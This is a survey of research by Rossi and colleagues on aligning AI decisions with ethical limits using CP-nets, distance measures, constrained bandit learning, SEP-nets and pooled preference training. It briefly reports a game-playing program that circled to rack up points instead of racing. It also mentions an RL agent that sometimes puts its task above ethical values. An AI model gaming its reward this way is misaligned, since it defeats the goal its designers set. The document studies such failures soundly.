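Greene and colleagues asked whether a group could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy agent". This seems awkward under the voting rules for mCP-nets. Under the majority rule, three guests who agree can outvote the ethical agent. Under the Pareto rule, the ethical agent can stop the group from ranking a wrong option above a right one, but a single guest who disagrees can make the two incomparable. Under the lexicographic rule with the ethical agent first, that agent always prevails, but the guests' preferences count only where it is indifferent. Options that are incomparable for the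 ethical agent are also incomparable for the group.

The team therefore wanted to replace preference aggregation with an operation they called fusion, which would combine preferences with constraints, values and ethical principles. Hard constraints would express the basic ethical laws. Other principles would be constraints with priorities that could depend on context, and they could be broken if that led to more good overall. A separate component would resolve conflicts, and limits on the probability of breaking an ethical law would guard against recklessness under uncertainty. Fusion cannot guarantee unanimity, because it must be able to reject an option that everyone involved wants. The paper describes what fusion should achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

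In Rossi's 2016 diagram of a moral group decision, each agent has an ethical order alongside a preference order, and the group has a shared ethical order. She wanted the result to be monotonic, meaning that if one agent adopts a more moral preference order, the group's choice should become more moral.

That condition requires a way to compare how moral two preference orders are. Rossi took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judging preferences and proposed ranking the preference orders themselves. Loreggia and colleagues suggested ranking CP-nets by their distance from a reference "moral CP-net".

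### The two-threshold procedure

In 2018, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Rossi and Venable turned this idea into a procedure. Their one-page conference paper, *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), states the principle behind it: when preferences and ethical principles conflict, the principles should win. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe how it works:

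1. Write the person's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical priorities as another.
2. Measure the distance between the two nets.
3. If the distance is within a first threshold, let the person's preferences decide alone.
4. Otherwise, go down the person's order from the top until an option is an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

The second threshold applies to single decisions. *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, student notes from a 2021 lecture on Loreggia's work, explains that the distance between the chosen option and the ethically best option must be less than this threshold.

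In her 2016 talk, Rossi considered merging the two nets into one, giving priority to the moral order, but the 2018 procedure keeps them separate. Rossi and Loreggia (2019) explain in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* that keeping them separate lets the designer choose how to combine them and lets different parties supply each one. In hiring, for example, the committee could supply its preferences over candidates, while the law supplies the priorities.

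### Measuring the distance

The Kendall tau distance between two complete rankings is the number of pairs that they order in opposite ways. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, extended it to the partial orders that CP-nets produce. Each pair of outcomes adds to the distance as follows:

- 0 if both nets order the pair the same way, or both leave it incomparable
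- 1 if they order it in opposite ways
- p if one net orders it and the other leaves it incomparable, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1

Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net orders gives a result between 0 and 1. The lower limit on p keeps the distance consistent. Suppose one net puts fish above meat, another puts meat above fish, and a third leaves them incomparable. The distance between the first two nets is 1, and their distances to the third add up to 2p. If p were below 0.5, the path through the third net would be shorter than the direct one.

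Rossi's diner, who prefers peaches to strawberries, can show how this works, although the calculation is not from the paper. Suppose the peaches come by air and the strawberries are local, so the ethical net puts strawberries first and otherwise matches the diner's. With p = 0.5, the 28 pairs of dinners contribute:

| Pairs of dinners | Number | Comparison of the two nets | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
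| Same fruit | 12 | Same order | 0 |
| Only the fruit differs | 4 | Opposite orders | 4 |
| Fruit differs, and so does the main course, the wine or both | 12 | One net orders the pair, the other does not | 6 |

The distance is 10/28, or about 0.36. If the first threshold is 0.3, the diner's preferences are too far from the ethical priorities to be the only basis for the choice.

The search for a compromise starts at the diner's favourite dinner of fish, white wine and peaches. The ethically best dinner is the same but with strawberries instead of peaches. If the designer measures the distance between dinners by counting the features that differ, these two are one apart. If a second threshold allows a distance of one, the diner can have the peaches. If it allows none, the diner gets the dinner with strawberries, which is one worsening flip below the favourite.

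The penalty p causes problems when the ethical order doesn't cover most features. Suppose it ranks only the fruit and leaves all other pairs of dinners incomparable. The distance from the peach lover then rises to 13/22, or 0.59, although the ethical demand is the same. Even a diner who prefers strawberries, which doesn't conflict with the ethical order, is at a distance of 9/22, or 0.41, and exceeds a threshold of 0.3. Counting only the pairs that the ethical order ranks would avoid this, giving a distance of 1 for the peach lover and 0 for the strawberry lover.

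### Faster substitutes

Computing the exact distance requires working out two partial orders whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. Loreggia and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in general even whether the distance is zero. They therefore devised a substitute distance, O-CPD, which applies to O-legal nets with yes-or-no features. It turns each net into a complete ranking, in which the earliest feature that differs between two outcomes decides their order, as the first differing letter does for two words in a dictionary. O-CPD is the share of pairs of outcomes that the two rankings order differently.

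Nobody has to write out the rankings, because the tables contain enough information:

1. Give each feature the same parents in both nets, by copying rows where one net has a parent that the other lacks.
2. Find the rows where the two nets disagree.
3. Add up the number of pairs that each of these rows reverses, and divide by the total number of pairs.

For m features, the formula is:

O-CPD = (sum over differing rows of 2^(f + m − 1 − q)) / (2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1))

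In this formula, f is the number of features that come after the row's feature in the shared order, and q is the number of that feature's parents. A row's weight doubles with each place its feature moves forward. In the dinner example, only the fruit row differs, and fruit has no parents. If fruit comes last, the result is 2^(0 + 2 − 0)/28 = 4/28. If it comes first, the result is 2^(2 + 2 − 0)/28 = 16/28. Both orders are allowed because fruit neither depends on the other features nor affects them.

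Loreggia and colleagues also proposed I-CPD, which doesn't require a shared order. It weights each differing row by 2^(m − 1 − q + s), where s is the number of features that depend directly on the row's feature. The printed formula divides by a sum with one term per feature, which would give exactly opposite dinner nets a distance of 16/14. If the sum instead has one term for every row of every table, their distance is 1, the intended maximum.

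A later paper, *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023), counts disagreements only on swaps, pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. Swaps are quick to check, and the count does not depend on the order of the features.

The measures give different verdicts on the same diner:

| Measure | Distance | Within a threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with p = 0.5 | 10/28 = 0.36 | no |
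| O-CPD, fruit last | 4/28 = 0.14 | yes |
| O-CPD, fruit in the middle | 8/28 = 0.29 | yes |
| O-CPD, fruit first | 16/28 = 0.57 | no |
| I-CPD, counting every row | 4/16 = 0.25 | yes |
| Share of swaps | 4/12 = 0.33 | no |

With O-CPD, whether the diner may have peaches depends on where the designer lists fruit in the order of features. The effect grows with the number of features. If two nets have nine independent features and disagree about one, the exact distance is about 0.26, but O-CPD ranges from 1/511 (0.002) to 256/511 (0.50), depending on where that feature is listed. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that the result can change with the order. A designer could compute O-CPD for several valid orders and treat the case as undecided if the verdicts differ.

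O-CPD also gives a justification for sequential voting. Loreggia and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no features, the sequential winner is also the winner in the nearest group whose members all have the same CP-net. For Alice, Bob and Carol, making everyone prefer fish to beef means changing only Bob's net, at a distance of 0.67, while making everyone prefer beef means changing the other two, at a total distance of 1.33. The nearest unanimous group therefore chooses fish with white wine, as the guests did when they voted on one feature at a time.

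### How accurate the substitutes are

For each size from 2 to 9 features, Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random CP-nets and compared the substitutes with the exact distance, using p = 0.5. At nine features, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair of nets, while O-CPD and I-CPD took 27 milliseconds.

Rossi and her colleagues tested accuracy by taking three nets at a time and checking which of the first two was closer to the third. On O-legal nets, O-CPD disagreed with the exact distance in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%. Two simpler measures, which compared the tables as lists of numbers, did worse. The paper also reports an average error of at most 10%, but its formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, so typical errors may be larger.

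These tests are better evidence about ranking nets by distance than about applying a threshold. Most pairs of random nets are a moderate distance apart, and very few are close together. The tests therefore include few cases where a person's preferences mostly agree with the ethical priorities, though such people may be common in practice. The team used random nets because it lacked real data, so the results don't show how well the substitutes work on real people's preferences.

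### CPMetric

The same four researchers then trained a neural network to estimate the exact distance. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with two matching halves. Each half takes one CP-net, represented by a matrix for its graph and a list of the preferences in its tables. Further layers combine the two halves and produce either a distance or one of ten intervals between 0 and 1.

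The team trained and tested CPMetric on random nets with 3 to 7 features, and kept the nets for testing separate from those for training. On average, its estimates were closer to the exact distance than those of I-CPD, and it was faster:

| Features | Average error, CPMetric | Average error, I-CPD | Time, CPMetric | Time, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.09 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.10 ms | 1.85 ms |
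| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.14 ms | 4.65 ms |

The errors are for the version that did best at each size, and the times are for comparing three nets. When the task was only to choose the right interval, CPMetric's advantage almost disappeared at seven features.

Training requires exact distances, which are slow to compute. The 900 training nets for each larger size form about 400,000 pairs. At 33 seconds per pair, labelling that many pairs of nine-feature nets would take about five months of computing. The team hoped that a network trained partly on small nets could work on larger ones, but left this for future work.

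Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues applied CPMetric to ethical checks in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (2019). One net represents the user's preferences, another the ethical priorities and a third a course of action. The system estimates whether the course of action is closer to the preferences or to the priorities. Their example is a driver who wants to go as fast as possible, even if it means running over small animals. The tests again used randomly generated nets.

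### What ethical compliance costs the person

In the 2018 work, Loreggia and colleagues also examined how much people lose when the procedure overrides their first choice. They reported that following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions as judged by the person's own preferences. The loss depends heavily on the second threshold. A generous threshold accepts options near the top of the person's order, so the person loses little, but those options may be further from what ethics recommends. A strict threshold can push the search far down that order, especially if the person's favourite and the ethically best option differ in many features.

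## How to learn ethical limits from people, and whether preferences are enough

The two-threshold procedure compares a person's preferences with an ethical order, which somebody has to write down. A parent who wants to keep violent films away from a child may find it easier to mark some films as suitable or unsuitable than to fill in the tables of a CP-net. Rossi and Mattei therefore describe learning from examples as a second route to what they call ethically bounded AI, meaning systems that are free to choose how to reach a goal within ethical limits. Without limits, a system can reach its stated goal in ways that nobody wanted. In one of their examples, a program in a boat-racing game went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly to raise its score, instead of racing.

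### Learning limits from examples

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, a paper that Rossi and Mattei co-wrote, apply this idea to film recommendations. They treat recommendation as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The system picks one option, sees the reward for that option only, and has to balance trying unfamiliar options against repeating successful ones. The system learns in two phases:

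1. **Teaching.** The system proposes recommendations, and a teacher, such as a parent, says whether each one is allowed. From the answers, the system learns to estimate how acceptable a recommendation is.
2. **Recommending.** The teacher is no longer there. The system learns from users' ratings which recommendations they like, and chooses the option with the highest combined score.

The combined score is:

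score = σ × expected reward + (1 − σ) × expected acceptability

The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the system follows only the teacher's examples, and at 1 it follows only the ratings. Suppose a horror film has an expected reward of 0.9 and an acceptability of 0.1, while a family film has 0.6 and 0.9. With σ = 0.25, the family film scores higher, 0.825 to 0.30. With σ = 0.75, the horror film scores higher, 0.70 to 0.675. A learned limit is therefore a soft constraint, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

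The researchers tested the system on real film ratings from the 100 most active users in a public dataset. The data contained neither ages nor limits, so they gave the users random ages based on the US census and drew up their own table of which genres each age group could see. After 100,000 teaching examples, the system made 50,000 recommendations. Regret is the average shortfall in reward compared with the best possible choice:

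| σ | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

With σ = 0.25, the learner violated no limits and did about as well as a system that knew the limits exactly, which had a regret of 0.229. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced regret by only 0.012 but increased violations more than elevenfold.

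A family would find it harder to get such results. No parent will answer 100,000 questions, and with 5,000 examples the system broke the limits 258 times at σ = 0.25. In the test, the system also received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to. If the film was unsuitable for a child, the system could offer it to an adult, which a recommender for one child can't do.

A second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, created a stronger conflict between reward and the rule. The researchers invented two patient traits and set a rule that patients with both should not get the drug. The system earned rewards only for prescribing the correct dose, so it lost reward whenever it followed the rule. With σ = 0.25 and 50,000 examples, its regret was similar to that of a system given the rule, but it still made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 decisions.

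*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) extended the approach to sequences of actions, using the game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for eating a dot and 200 for eating a ghost, but the researchers set an ethical limit against eating ghosts. The system inferred rewards that would explain demonstrations of play within this limit. It then learned one policy from these rewards and another from the game's own points, and a separate component chose between the two policies at each step.

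Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this blurs the line between morality and success in the game. The inferred rewards include a strong penalty for eating ghosts but also the game's ordinary goals, so there is no separate standard for calling the behaviour moral. This is a problem for Rossi's approach, because a major reason for having two policies was to keep ethics apart from other goals. The objection applies less to the film recommender, whose teacher judges only whether a recommendation is allowed.

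Rossi and others later worked on learning soft constraints from demonstrations in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). Soft constraints are weighted, and the system learns their penalties, so nobody has to write them down.

### Who decides the limits

All these methods assume that someone has the authority to teach. A parent has the authority to limit which films a child watches, but it is less clear who has it for a system that serves many countries. Rossi and Mattei list "Who Decides the Ethical Boundary?" among their open questions. Principles differ between cultures and change over time, so a system would need some way to adapt after its release. Rossi and Mattei also ask whether human values suit machines at all, since machines have abilities that people lack but do not feel the guilt and empathy that help people behave ethically.

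If the ethical limits are written rules and the preferences are a learned policy, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them. Combining several ethically bounded systems also doesn't guarantee that the whole will be ethically bounded. Rossi and Mattei want consumer groups, policy makers and the people affected to take part in setting limits, but they don't propose a procedure for settling disagreements.

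### When people accept cutting in line

People make exceptions even to rules they agree on. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues, including Rossi, studied exceptions to the rule against cutting in line. They expected people to let a deli customer skip the line for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, although both cause the same delay.

The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They assigned each person at random to one of three settings: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). The scenarios included a customer who had dropped a spoon, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, someone about to vomit, and a traveller whose flight would leave in three hours.

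Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable in each scenario. They also estimated how it would affect the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in line, and the line as a whole. They then estimated how things would turn out if everyone in that situation cut in, and how likely the situation was. Half the participants answered these questions before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference to the verdicts.

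Support for cutting in line varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. A strict rule against cutting in would have produced low support everywhere, and a rule that allows it only for people who don't want the line's main service, such as a customer who needs a new spoon, would have split the scenarios into two clear groups. The averages alone don't prove that individuals think flexibly, because people who each follow a different strict rule could also produce graded support. Better evidence is that participants' verdicts were most closely related to their estimates of what would happen if everyone did the same. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear influence.

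An ordinary CP-net has no place for circumstances that nobody chooses, such as being at an airport, or for estimates of consequences. Awad and colleagues therefore extended CP-nets to SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variables:

- **Scenario** variables describe the circumstances, here the place and the reason for cutting in. Nobody ranks their values.
- **Evaluation** variables hold estimates, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be.
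- **Preference** variables work as in a CP-net. Here there is only one, whether to accept cutting in.

A direct arrow from a scenario variable to the preference represents a quick rule, such as "never at the airport", while a path through the evaluation variables represents deliberation. The idea comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, which Rossi and Loreggia had already suggested as a model for combining machine learning with logical reasoning.

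The researchers then tested how well SEP-nets predicted a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and that participant's own estimates. One version, SEP-Table, sorts the estimates into four groups for each question and looks up the most common verdict in each group. Another, SEP-SVM, uses a standard classification method, the support vector machine, for this step. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a short summary of the study, report these results:

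| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 259 ms |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| VORACE (neural networks) | 71.7% | 181,955 ms |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6,157 ms |

The summary's abstract describes SEP-nets as better than standard methods, but the best SEP-net only matches XGBoost in accuracy. The SEP-net's advantages are faster training and a structure that people can read.

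The test also doesn't show whether a SEP-net could recognise a new exception. Its tables cover only the 25 reasons in the study, so it predicted further answers about familiar cases. A machine using it would also have to estimate the consequences itself, whereas the study's participants supplied those estimates. Where people disagreed, the tables record the most common verdict. The 2022 paper describes the work as descriptive ethics, meaning it concerns what people think is right, not what is right.

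Other researchers have used line-cutting to test language models. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses a separate set of scenarios with 403 participants and adds a classroom to the three places. The scenarios also vary whether the person has already waited and received what they waited for. For example, someone who was given a rotten apple has waited but still has nothing to eat.

By 2025, Rossi and her co-authors were arguing that neither of the usual ways to control AI, rigid rules and specified rewards, was enough. They wrote in their summary that rigid rules can block reasonable actions or permit harmful ones, and that people's ability to judge exceptions also shows the limits of specifying rewards.

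### Whether preferences capture values

Rossi argued for using preference tools in ethics because both preferences and ethical theories put actions in order. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that such an order leaves out much of what people value. They mainly criticize the common practice of representing preferences as a single numerical score, called a utility or reward, but part of their argument also applies to CP-nets.

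A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. Suppose one diner avoids meat for the sake of animals and another dislikes the taste. Both prefer fish to meat, and their CP-nets may be identical. If a host offers meat grown from cells without killing an animal, the first diner may welcome it while the second still refuses. The host couldn't predict this from the nets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that to predict what people would want in new situations, a system needs to understand the values behind their preferences, such as health, honesty or beauty.

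They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find the two options incomparable, and a single score cannot represent that.

Rossi's work has a partial answer, because the partial orders she uses allow incomparability. If a CP-net has one feature for political freedom and another for material security, and neither depends on the other, the two countries are incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend CP-nets as one way to represent incomplete preferences. But a standard CP-net still ranks the values within each feature, so it allows incomparability only between features.

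The decision procedures often reintroduce a common scale even where the orders leave options incomparable. The two-threshold procedure turns the conflict between taste and ethics into a distance, and the film recommender adds reward and acceptability together. Someone has to choose the threshold or σ, which determines how much ethics counts against enjoyment, and the formalism gives no reason for any particular setting.

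Rossi's separation of ethics from taste answers another complaint more directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. Someone may enjoy a cruel joke and still think that a public chatbot shouldn't tell it. A designer can record both views by using one order for taste and another for ethics. However, the ethical order only ranks options, so it doesn't record why the joke is wrong.

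SEP-nets come closer to including reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: evaluate the options by each value, weigh the values against each other where possible, and decide. The evaluation variables in a SEP-net cover part of the first step. But for the question "what if everyone did this?", the net stores only a number, and the participant has to imagine the consequences to arrive at it.

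Another approach gives each value its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2026 system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks several values and learns to satisfy them in order, starting with the highest. This keeps the values distinct, but their ranking never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. A CP-net can express this reversal because its preferences can depend on context. The 2026 system also treats the agent's own task as one of the values. The task never ranks first, but it can rank above some ethical values, and the agent will then sometimes put its task before those values.

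### Pooled choices in the training of language models

Developers often train language models on people's preferences without an explicit structure like a CP-net. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods usually assume that one set of preferences explains everyone's choices.

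| | Pooled training | Rossi's approach |
|---|---|---|
| People who disagree | One shared score | A separate CP-net for each person, then a vote |
| Pairs that someone can't compare | The score ranks them or makes them tie | They can stay incomparable |
| Ethics and taste | Mixed in the same choices | Two separate orders |
| Possible options | Any text | Combinations of listed features |

The last row explains much of the appeal of pooled training. A dinner has a few obvious features, but nobody can list in advance every feature that might make an answer to an arbitrary question good or bad.

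Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine how much utility can be lost when people's preferences are pooled. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 10 means that users may get, on average, only a tenth of the utility they could have had.

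They assume each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing answer A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))). Here u is that person's utility for an answer, and β measures how consistently people choose the answer they like better.

The following example, which is not from the paper, uses β = 10. Suppose 60 of 100 users value answer A at 0.3 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. The larger group chooses A about 95% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. A therefore wins about 57% of all comparisons, and a model trained to maximise the pooled score will give answer A. A's average utility is 0.18, less than half of B's 0.40.

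The paper's general bounds, leaving out terms that become negligible as β grows, are:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2, the best that any method can guarantee |
| RLHF and DPO, with no limit on how far training can change the model | At least β |
| RLHF and DPO in the full setting, where training must keep the model close to its starting point | At least exponential in β, or unbounded, depending on how developers choose the pairs |

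Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any alternative. In the majority cycle between fish, beef and pasta, it would choose each dish a third of the time. It doesn't solve every problem of pooling preferences, since it would also choose A in the example with two answers. The bounds describe worst cases and don't measure how much satisfaction users of existing models lose.

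The explicit approach has a similar weakness, because CP-nets record which option a person prefers but not how strongly. A majority vote between A and B would also choose A, by 60 to 40, even if the 60 users barely cared. Noisy comparisons can have an advantage here, because people who care little choose less consistently. If the 60 users valued A at only 0.01, they would choose it about 52% of the time, and B would win the pooled comparison with about 69%. The Pareto rule would not choose between A and B.

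Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. The people affected should negotiate these standards. Rossi's separate ethical order could represent some of them, with different orders for a hiring system and a film recommender. But people will disagree about the standards too. If they settle this by ranking the proposals and combining their rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to that decision as well.
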